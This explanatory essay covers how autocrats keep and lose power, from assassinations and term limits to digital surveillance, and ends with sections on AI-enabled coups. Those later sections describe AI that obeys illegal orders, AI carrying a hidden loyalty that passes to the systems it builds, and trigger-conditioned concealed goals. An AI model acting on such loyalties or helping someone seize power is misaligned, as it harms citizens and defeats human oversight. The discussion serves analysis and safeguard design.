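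Assassination seems to have different effects. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken, who had earlier studied leaders' deaths from illness and accidents, compared countries where an assassination attempt killed the leader with countries where it failed. This is a good comparison because an attempt's success can depend on luck, which has little to do with the state of the country. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall earlier than planned, shortly before a bomb exploded there. Jones and Olken found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. A move to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one.

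Failed attempts may account for part of this gap, since a ruler who survives one has a reason and an excuse to crack down. The result is also an average over few deaths, and killing a ruler does not always end the regime. When Islamists killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, his vice-president Hosni Mubarak took over and kept the regime going for almost thirty years.

### How kings and emperors fell

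Violence was a much larger part of the risk premodern rulers faced. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs between AD 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered, a risk of roughly 1% per year of rule. Including deaths in battle and from other violence, the share who died violently was 22%. Both murder and death in battle became less common over the period.

Roman emperors were in more danger. Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, applied the statistics of machine failure to 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius (died AD 395). He found that 62% died violently. The risk of violent death was very high in the first year, fell as the reign went on, and rose again after about twelve years. The late rise is less certain, because few emperors lasted that long.

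Rome never settled who should inherit the throne, so any general with a loyal army could hope to take it. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell compared succession rules for 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer monarchs in states with primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. A known heir gives courtiers someone to rally around when the king dies, so they have less reason to plot beforehand. A son is also usually young enough to wait for the throne, whereas a brother of the king's age may die before inheriting it. Secure dynasties may have found primogeniture easier to adopt, which would explain part of the pattern.

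Most modern dictators have no such rule to rely on. If a dictator names a successor, the successor's supporters may try to put him in power early. If he names no one, his allies have to worry about a power struggle. Mubarak's apparent plan to hand power to his son alienated other insiders before the 2011 revolution. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan seemed to have solved the problem in 2019, when he passed the presidency to a chosen ally and kept control of the Security Council. But during mass protests in January 2022, that ally forced Nazarbayev out of the council and arrested his former intelligence chief.

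### How often rulers gave up power freely

The counts above give a rough upper limit on the share of rulers who could have stayed in power but chose to leave. If Svolik's 316 rulers were two-thirds of all those who lost power, the total was about 470. Subtracting the 316 and the 79 natural deaths leaves about 75 to 80 rulers, or one in six. Some of these lost an election or a vote among their colleagues, so the true share must be smaller. Julius Nyerere probably had the choice to stay when he gave up Tanzania's presidency in 1985, though he led the ruling party for another five years.

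Term limits offer a more direct test, because they set a date when a ruler has to leave or break the rules. The political scientist Kristin McKie, whom Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite, found that about a third of the leaders who reached their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and about half of those who tried failed. A 2020 study of presidents since 2000, by Mila Versteeg and colleagues, also found that about a third tried, and about half outside the strongest democracies. Most presidents who tried used legal means, such as amending the constitution, and public resistance stopped them more often than courts did.

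Many leaders obey term limits, but they usually face parties, voters or soldiers who could enforce the limit, as the consuls and tribunes could with early Roman dictators. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how people with unchecked power behave. Autocrats who get past the limit tend to stay. Of thirteen who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, twelve stayed at least another decade or died in office.

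Daniel Treisman, in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), reviewed transitions to democracy since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately chose to share or give up power in at most a third of them. In about two-thirds, they made a mistake while trying to keep power. They called an election and lost it, started a war and lost it, or began reforms they could not control. For example, Poland's communists agreed to partly free elections in 1989, and the opposition won almost every seat it could contest.

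Hindsight may bias Treisman's judgements, because a reasonable gamble looks like a mistake once it has failed. A ruler who might have lost everything in a revolution could sensibly risk an election. But that ruler would still be acting under pressure, so would not count among the rulers who gave up power when they had no need to.

### What fear of punishment does

Rulers often have good reason to fear leaving power. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed soon after they lost power, compared with 37% of the leaders of dominant-party regimes. What happened to rulers also depended on what replaced the regime. The table shows the share who escaped exile, prison and death when their regime fell.

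| Regime that fell | New autocracy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-party | 36% | 80% |
| Military | 37% | 63% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% |

A party or an army can survive a transition and protect its former leader, but a personalist ruler has usually weakened any organisation that could protect him. He therefore has more reason to fight to the end. Over 80% of personalist regime collapses involved force. Among autocracies of all kinds, fewer than one in five of those that fell by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders.

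The figures don't prove that fear of punishment causes the violence. Personalist rulers may suffer worse fates because they did more harm, or because they refused to leave peacefully. But several studies that Geddes and colleagues cite found that dictators who fear punishment are also more likely to start wars, perhaps to rally support at home. If those studies are right, the threat of punishment can make a ruler more dangerous while he is in power.

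Kendall-Taylor and Frantz suggest offering dictators a safe exit for this reason. Such an offer may save lives, but it lets a killer go free and may lead other rulers to expect the same. The promise of safety is also hard to make believable. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in 2003 during a civil war and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later, Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in the atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone.

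## How surveillance technology affects the survival of autocracies

Coups and mass protests often surprise a ruler because the people who take part have hidden their views until then. If he knew what his subjects and colleagues really thought, he could arrest plotters early or address people's grievances. But people who fear him hide bad news and their own opinions, so repression can leave him knowing less. Rulers use surveillance to find out what people hide from them.

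### Why feared rulers know less

In 1989, Romania's ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu gave a speech in Bucharest to a crowd that his officials had assembled to support him. The crowd turned on him, and video of the speech shows his shock. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued from cases like this that as a ruler becomes more threatening, people become more afraid to say what they think, which gives him more reason to feel insecure.

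Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, used a simple model to work out when this is true. Neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether he is popular. If he is, crowds always cheer him. If he isn't, they cheer with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the chance that he is popular was *p* to begin with, a cheering crowd changes it to

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

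Suppose the chance that a ruler is popular, *p*, is 40%, and a popular ruler always hears cheers. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear cheers 20% of the time, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 77%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler would hear cheers 90% of the time, cheering raises that chance only to 43%.

Repression also makes it cheaper to mobilise the security forces, because they are already trained and on the payroll. So the most repressive rulers in the model survive by mobilising them whatever the crowd does. Mild rulers survive because their opponents believe the public's support is real and don't challenge them. Rulers lose power only at intermediate levels of repression, where people are frightened enough to fake their support but mobilising is still so expensive that the ruler takes the risk of assuming the support is real.

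Ceaușescu does not fit this middle range well, since he ran one of the harshest police states in Eastern Europe. The model also assumes that the security forces obey, which the Romanian army stopped doing.

The economist Timur Kuran calls the hiding of political views preference falsification, and points out that it misleads other citizens as well as the ruler. Suppose ten people all hate the regime. The first will protest alone. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth once three are, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Only the first person protests. But if the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other protester, each person who joins brings in the next, until all ten are protesting.

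A secret police force that knew what everyone privately thought of the regime would find the same ten opponents before and after this change. To predict the protest, it would also have to know how many others each person needed to see protest before joining, which people may not know about themselves.

### The Stasi

East Germany tried to solve the information problem with human labour. By 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and at least 170,000 informers. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate of one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships could train, pay and supervise so many people.

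East Germany's Stasi had good information on the regime's known opponents. In June 1989 it estimated that opposition groups had about 2,500 members. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, most of whom had never belonged to such a group. The police let them pass, and Moscow did not intend to send troops to save the regime. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Better information would probably not have saved East Germany's leaders in 1989, because they were unwilling to shoot protesters and could no longer rely on the Soviet army, which had rescued the regime in 1953. But the regime had lasted forty years, and nobody knows how much sooner it would have fallen without the Stasi.

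Stasi spying did lasting damage to the people who lived under it. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared neighbouring places on either side of East Germany's internal administrative borders. These places were otherwise similar, but the Stasi's regional offices recruited informers at different rates. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. The 2019 version of the study also reports lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment there.

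Digital surveillance may provoke less resentment than informants do, because no neighbour or colleague has to betray anyone. The political scientist Xu Xu has compared the two in China using an experiment, a national survey and evidence from the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. According to the summary of Xu's talk in Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022), both deter people from political activity, but digital surveillance is unintrusive enough to spread quickly without much resistance. However, Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes Chinese citizens follow rules more closely only at first, and that the effect fades as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risks of disobeying.

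### Arrests in place of welfare

A ruler who can't tell his enemies from everyone else has a reason to treat everyone fairly well. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, ten of whom would organise a protest if enough others were willing to join. The government could give everyone benefits worth 5, at a total cost of 5,000, so that most people stay at home. Or it could jail the organisers, at a cost of 100 per detainee. If only one suspect in ten is really an organiser, it has to detain 100 people to catch all ten, which costs 10,000, so the benefits are cheaper. If surveillance raises the share to one in two, it has to detain only 20 people, which costs 2,000, so it is cheaper to jail them and cut the benefits.

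*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) tested this idea on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that linked population databases to internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. About 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu estimates that counties in the early prefectures then spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security than they would have otherwise. The lower estimate accounts for each county's spending in the previous year.

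The second phase put camera systems in 660 pilot counties and districts. Recorded political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per pilot county per year, compared with an average of 0.13 across all counties. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in counties with early surveillance, and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in the pilot counties. Xu concludes that a better-informed dictator leaves citizens worse off.

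The prisoner result is more convincing, because the ministry spread the pilots fairly evenly across the country and past arrests did not predict which places it chose. It also held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. But the effect is small. An extra 0.1 prisoners per county comes to about 66 a year across all the pilots. The gap between pilot and other counties had also closed by 2017, perhaps because police had already jailed most of the active dissidents or because the rest had learned to hide. The rise in security spending is weaker evidence of repression, since running a surveillance system costs money even if the police arrest nobody.

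### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial-recognition software. Only about a quarter of the reports were about protests, and the rest were about public demands or threats. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

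Working out whether the software reduces unrest is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Some conditions make unrest more likely, and local officials can't control them. If facial recognition works, such weather should cause less unrest in places that already have a lot of it. In the basic version, with everything in standard deviations,

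effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (existing stock of facial-recognition software).

In a prefecture with one standard deviation more software than average, the effect of the weather is 0.69, a quarter smaller than in an average prefecture. Software bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly change this effect, and neither did cameras alone. According to the paper, a larger combined stock of cameras and software reduced the effect by half, but its estimates imply a reduction of more than 60%.

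In ordinary weather, more software made almost no difference to unrest, and places with more software and cameras combined had somewhat more unrest, so these results don't show that facial recognition reduces total unrest by a quarter. The result for software alone was also only marginally significant in two of the four versions. Beraja and colleagues caution that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

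In China, people still do much of the surveillance. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the Communist Party merged digital tools with neighbourhood organisations after 2012. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimated that perhaps 1% of China's population act as informers.

Even this combination did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when crowds in several cities demanded an end to Covid lockdowns and a few people called on Xi Jinping to resign. Police used phone data to trace protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

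### The export of surveillance systems

Government demand has helped Chinese firms sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. Many were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting, although exports were rare, with 176 deals among 7,837 firms.

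In a later paper on trade in surveillance AI, the same team found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

Both Chinese and Israeli companies have supplied surveillance technology to autocracies. Frantz and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company Huawei had installed surveillance technology in over a dozen autocracies by 2019, and that private Israeli companies had sold spying software to governments including those of Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. In September 2025, researchers and journalists published findings from a large leak of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. The files showed that it had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with systems for filtering and monitoring internet traffic.

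Buying the equipment doesn't determine how a government uses it. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and points out that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some much less advanced ones use a lot of it. A government can also shut down the internet without much technology.

### Propaganda, censorship and language models

A ruler has less need to find his opponents if most people think he is doing a good job. Treisman and the economist Sergei Guriev argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many modern autocrats rely on this kind of support. These rulers hold elections and let a few critical newspapers survive, but they control most of what people see and present themselves as competent. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share that Guriev and Treisman class as ruling by fear fell from about 60% of those who took power in the 1970s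 to less than 10% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share ruling by spin rose from 13% to 53%.

The shift from rule by fear to rule by spin is real, but it may be reversible. In Guriev and Treisman's view, Vladimir Putin ruled by spin but then returned to fear, and Russian courts have given long prison sentences to critics of the invasion of Ukraine. Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killing tended to increase too. In Egypt, for example, the government reportedly put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 of them. Digital tools therefore don't seem to replace violence in the short run, and may help a regime target it.

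Much censorship works without frightening anyone. The political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes open threats from two quieter methods: making information slow or awkward to reach, and burying it under other material. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) explains that these quieter methods are less likely to provoke a backlash because people may not notice them. It also cites 2025 research arguing that censoring harmless material gets people used to censorship in general.

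Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make all of this cheaper because they can process the meaning of text. An older filter that blocks the name of a protest site misses jokes and historical allusions that refer to the site without naming it. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. TechCrunch could not establish who had built the system.

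There is similar evidence for monitoring. In February 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had banned accounts whose users asked for help with the code and sales material for a tool that searched Western social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese security services. In October OpenAI described another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked for help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. OpenAI's evidence comes only from people who used an American product, and a request for a plan doesn't show that anyone carried it out.

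In 2023, a website linked to Russian propaganda began using a language model to rewrite articles. Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that the site then published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and that readers found its articles about as persuasive as before. But the articles were aimed at Americans, so the study provides little evidence about whether such propaganda makes Russians more loyal.

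These cases document the use or attempted use of language models, but none shows that the models have made protest rarer or an autocracy more secure. The larger studies of digital repression can't show this either, because their data end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### How technology can mislead a ruler

A ruler can use machines to check some of what his officials tell him. Local governments in China used to run their own air-quality monitors and often underreported pollution. The central government then installed automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. The economist Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in 2022 that reported levels of one common pollutant immediately rose by about 35%. Some officials in Xi'an went to prison for stuffing cotton into the new monitors' sensors. The better information probably made people healthier, which is evidence that a better-informed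 autocrat isn't always worse for his subjects.

Most of what a ruler wants to know is harder to measure. In *Juking the Stats*, a study of China, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace explains that central governments use economic statistics to judge local officials, which gives the officials a reason to falsify them. He found that the gap between provinces' reported growth and their growth in electricity use widened in years when their leadership changed. An AI system trained on the official growth figures would learn the exaggeration too.

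Opinions are even harder to detect, because people who know that a machine reads their messages will censor themselves as they would in front of an informer. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda make text more uniform, and that this affects any AI trained on it, including AI developed in democracies. In earlier work, they found that software trained on a censored Chinese encyclopedia associated democracy with more negative words than software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia did.

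Yang and Roberts also point out that autocracies can train their systems on uncensored data from democracies. The summary of their essay on the *Journal of Democracy*'s website gives autocracies "the advantage" for this reason. Foreign data could help a censor recognise a banned argument, but it would be much less useful for finding out what farmers in a particular county privately think of their party secretary.

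In the *Foreign Affairs* article *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI can make a dictator's mistakes worse. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, they warn that it can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

Suppose a northern and a southern district each have 100 opponents of the regime, but the police expect trouble in the north and send four-fifths of their officers there. They catch 40 opponents in the north and 10 in the south. A program trained on these arrests will rate the north four times as dangerous and recommend sending even more officers there, so the southern opponents can organise with less interference. A newspaper or an opposition politician could point out the mistake in a democracy, but in an autocracy the official who runs the program may know about it and be too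 frightened to speak.

This argument is plausible and supported by examples, but nobody has shown that autocrats who use AI make worse decisions overall. A ruler's errors also don't necessarily protect his subjects. In Xinjiang, where the Uyghurs live, Chinese police used a system that flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, according to a 2019 Human Rights Watch investigation. These are terrible ways to identify terrorists. Accurate surveillance matters most to rulers who want to limit arrests, but the Chinese authorities were willing to detain huge numbers of harmless people, perhaps a million or more, so false alarms mattered little to them.

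### Whether regimes last longer

Frantz and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether digital repression keeps autocracies in power. They combined expert ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring and internet filtering and shutdowns, into an index and compared it with protests and regime collapses between 2001 and 2017. The index doesn't cover facial recognition or other street surveillance.

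When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest drop from the usual 58%.

The main example is Cambodia, where the government temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013 and later set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. Recorded protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But protests may have fallen because security forces shot dead several striking garment workers in January 2014, or because a court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

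The evidence on survival is weaker. In an average year, 3.7% of the autocracies collapsed. Frantz and colleagues first compared regimes with each other and found that a one-unit higher score went with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower. If a difference like that lasted, the average life of a regime would rise from

1 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 27 years to 1 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 42 years.

That would be a huge effect, but it may not be real. It was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues tested whether a regime became safer after increasing its own digital repression, they found an effect close to zero. Strong regimes may simply be better able to afford digital repression. But the data contain only 41 collapses, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein 2025) has since provided ratings for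 2005 to 2024, which would allow a longer test.

These tools may also do less to keep a ruler in power than to maintain public order, because protests are only one of the dangers he faces. The ruler in the earlier example has an 8% yearly risk of losing power, including 1 percentage point from uprisings and 3.5 from insiders. If surveillance halves the risk from uprisings, the total falls to 7.5%, and his expected time in power rises only from 12.5 to 13.3 years. If it also halves the risk from insiders, the total falls to 5.75%, and he can expect about 17 years.

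Rulers spy on their colleagues, and may learn more from a general's phone than from his public speeches. But coups and elite plots are secret until they happen, so researchers have little data on how many of them surveillance has prevented. The people who run the surveillance can also become a threat, since they know who is disloyal and can hide their own plans. In 1979, the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at a private dinner.

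## How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

Every past ruler needed other people to carry out his orders, and those people could refuse. Before the Leipzig march of 9 October 1989, East Germany's ruling party had openly threatened to use firearms to end the protests "once and for all", according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. About 8,000 members of the security forces stood ready, but the crowd was so large that the city's police chief suggested a retreat. The party leader, Erich Honecker, was not available in Berlin, the museum adds, and the forces withdrew. They seem to have hesitated rather than mutinied, but a ruler who needs thousands of people to act is vulnerable to both.

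Civilian officials can refuse too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency ten months later.

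But many people do obey. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, police chiefs sent about 300 officers to the entrances of the National Assembly. The Constitutional Court later found that the national police chief had known the orders were unlawful, according to the Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Yoon also sent troops, but citizens and lawmakers barricaded the building, and the Assembly voted against martial law within two and a half hours. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that a trial court has sentenced Yoon to life in prison and the police chief to 12 years, though appeals continue. Officials who receive a similar order will know about those sentences when they decide whether to obey.

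Even if most people obey, needing many of them makes a coup risky. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or informing on the plotters. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

If machines do most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%.

The first figure is too low for a real coup, because plotters choose their helpers carefully and people are more willing to join a coup that looks certain to succeed. Many coups have succeeded with far more than five participants. But the fewer people a coup needs, the lower the chance that one of them will refuse. Adding more AI systems doesn't restore that chance if they are all copies of one system, because they will usually all obey or all refuse.

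### How an AI-enabled coup could happen

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group in which AI does work that once needed many willing people. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They are describing AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. When they published their paper in April 2025, they considered the AI of the time far short of this.

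To estimate how large an AI workforce could become, they take the computing power that the largest AI company might have by 2030, about 10^23 operations per second, and divide it by estimates for one human brain, which range from 10^13 to 10^17:

10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million

10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion.

One company could run between a million and 10 billion AI workers day and night if AI matches human experts while using no more computation than a brain. Nobody can yet confirm that it will.

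Such a workforce could help someone seize power in several ways, which require different things to go wrong.

| Danger | Who is best placed | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Heads of state, military officials, heads of AI projects | AI can do the work of soldiers or officials, institutions rely on it, and it obeys the leader even when his orders are illegal |
| AI with a hidden loyalty | Heads of AI projects | They can alter the system unnoticed, tests miss the change, and a government or army then installs it |
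| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Heads of AI projects, senior officials | One project is far ahead, only a few people can use its best systems freely, and everyone else reacts too late |

An army could acquire machines loyal to one man without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry as tension with a rival grows. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. He would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

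Writing a better rule for when an AI should refuse orders is also hard. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is breaking the law. An AI that refuses every disputed order could paralyse a legitimate government, and one that accepts them could serve a usurper. The people giving the orders could also lie to the AI about what is happening.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. The danger is greatest if a company has already replaced most of its researchers with AI that obeys the chief executive, because few people would be left to notice what the executive asked it to do. AI systems with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the systems they help build, until the army was using one of them. Researchers have trained language models to conceal a goal until they encounter a particular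 trigger, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Their argument depends on whether methods for hiding a loyalty improve faster than methods for detecting one, and they acknowledge that detection will improve too.

Exclusive access to advanced AI would matter even if armies had no robots, since a leader with far better strategy, propaganda and legal advice than anyone else could remove the limits on his power one at a time. The size of one project's lead would depend on how quickly AI improves once it does all the research on its own successors. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that point, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years. If that happened, a project four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote rambling paragraphs, trailed ChatGPT.

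Other trends favor more competition. Each year, the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5-fold, but the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold, so less wealthy groups can often catch up within a year or two. More than twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Davidson and colleagues think the reasons to expect concentration are stronger, but these trends make a long monopoly less certain.

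Their argument is about leaders' opportunity to seize power, and they make no claim about how many would want to. They expect that many of those who did seize power would not have set out to. For example, a chief executive might at first want only to protect the company from a regulator.

### AI income and the intelligence curse

A government could also stop needing its people's money. Davidson and colleagues expect that a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to help its people prosper, like a ruler who relies on oil revenue. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same point about democracies, which now benefit from having healthy, contented citizens who work and pay tax. Writers on AI call this the "intelligence curse".

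Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which adds $400,000 to her lifetime earnings, and it taxes the added earnings at 30%. It gets back $120,000, more than it spent. If competition from AI halves the gain in earnings, the government gets back only $60,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop funding the schooling, even though it would still raise her earnings by twice its cost. So this financial incentive to invest in people could disappear long before AI can do every job.

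AI could be worse than oil because it could also do the work of the officials oil states still need. The prospect of running out of oil also gives a state a reason to develop other industries, but AI would not run out.

The most obvious objection is that elected governments already spend heavily on people who will never repay the money, such as pensioners, because those people vote. Democratic Norway also shared its oil money widely. Supporters of the argument can reply that voting has never been people's only leverage. Governments have also had to worry about strikes, falling tax receipts and soldiers who sympathise with protesters, and nobody knows how well elections would survive without those pressures.

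Another objection is that generosity would become very cheap. If AI made a country ten times as rich, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take only about a tenth of its income, so even a slightly kind or slightly nervous ruler might pay for it. This is plausible, but oil made such generosity affordable in both Qatar and Equatorial Guinea, and only Qatar's rulers were generous.

AI might also never be concentrated enough to have the political effects of oil. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts the comparison but proposes making AI available to everyone as the solution. 80,000 Hours thinks that strong commercial competition could give ordinary people ever more capable models and even out differences between people. That would help them organise and start businesses, but it would do less for their incomes if a few companies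 still owned the computers and robots that produced most of the wealth.

### Losing leverage without a coup

In a coup, someone decides to take power, usually breaks the law, and gives opponents a moment to resist. South Korean lawmakers knew on the night of 3 December 2024 that they had to vote down martial law. People could also lose their leverage gradually, without any plot. A ministry might replace clerks because software makes fewer mistakes, and an army might replace drivers to save lives. Each step could be legal and sensible, and elections could continue throughout, but the people replaced could no longer threaten to strike or refuse to serve.

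In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human participation. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a council that includes AI executives runs all AI development in the US. The executives' AI systems draft the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news, so every major decision goes the executives' way without their needing to seize power, and few people see anything wrong. The experts that 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about whether the greatest danger is power grabs, concentrated wealth or this kind of control over information.

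Measures that catch plotters do little to stop a gradual change that nobody planned. To preserve people's leverage, societies would have to decide who owns AI systems, how to tax them, and which jobs should stay with humans even when machines are cheaper. The gradual change also makes a coup easier. In the example of the 100 necessary people, ordinary automation could reduce the number needed to five before anyone had thought of seizing power.

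### How far replacement had gone by late 2026

AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own research, which matters for hidden loyalties because human researchers are the most likely to notice tampering. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company got this figure by having its own models rate the work, which people still supervised.

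The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as an assistant. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

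In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. But the pace of progress only doubled, so either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or the pace depends on more than their own productivity.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

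People inside AI companies also have better AI than the public. METR saw test scores for three internal models stronger than any the public had used. But many employees were using such models, which is very different from one executive having sole access.

Armies are much further from doing without people. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and flying drones, which people steered from a distance. Some drones in that war can follow a target on their own after jamming cuts the radio link. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't ban weapons that select targets by themselves. People still have to build, transport, repair and direct these machines, so no ruler could yet control a country with machines alone.

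### The proposed safeguards and what exists

To guard against AI that is openly loyal to a leader, Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want military command structures that prevent any one person from directing enough AI systems to seize power, for example by requiring several officials to approve major orders.

Some developers have published rules of the first kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it under pressure. Anthropic's constitution also covers its general-access models but not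 every specialised one, so a model built for an army could have different rules.

A supplier can also write limits into its contracts, but a customer with other suppliers can replace one that refuses a use. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government moved to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department.

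Having several suppliers helps protect against hidden loyalties, because an executive at one company would control only part of the force. The Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. But Davidson and colleagues warn that separate suppliers give little protection if they all used the same company's AI to build their systems.

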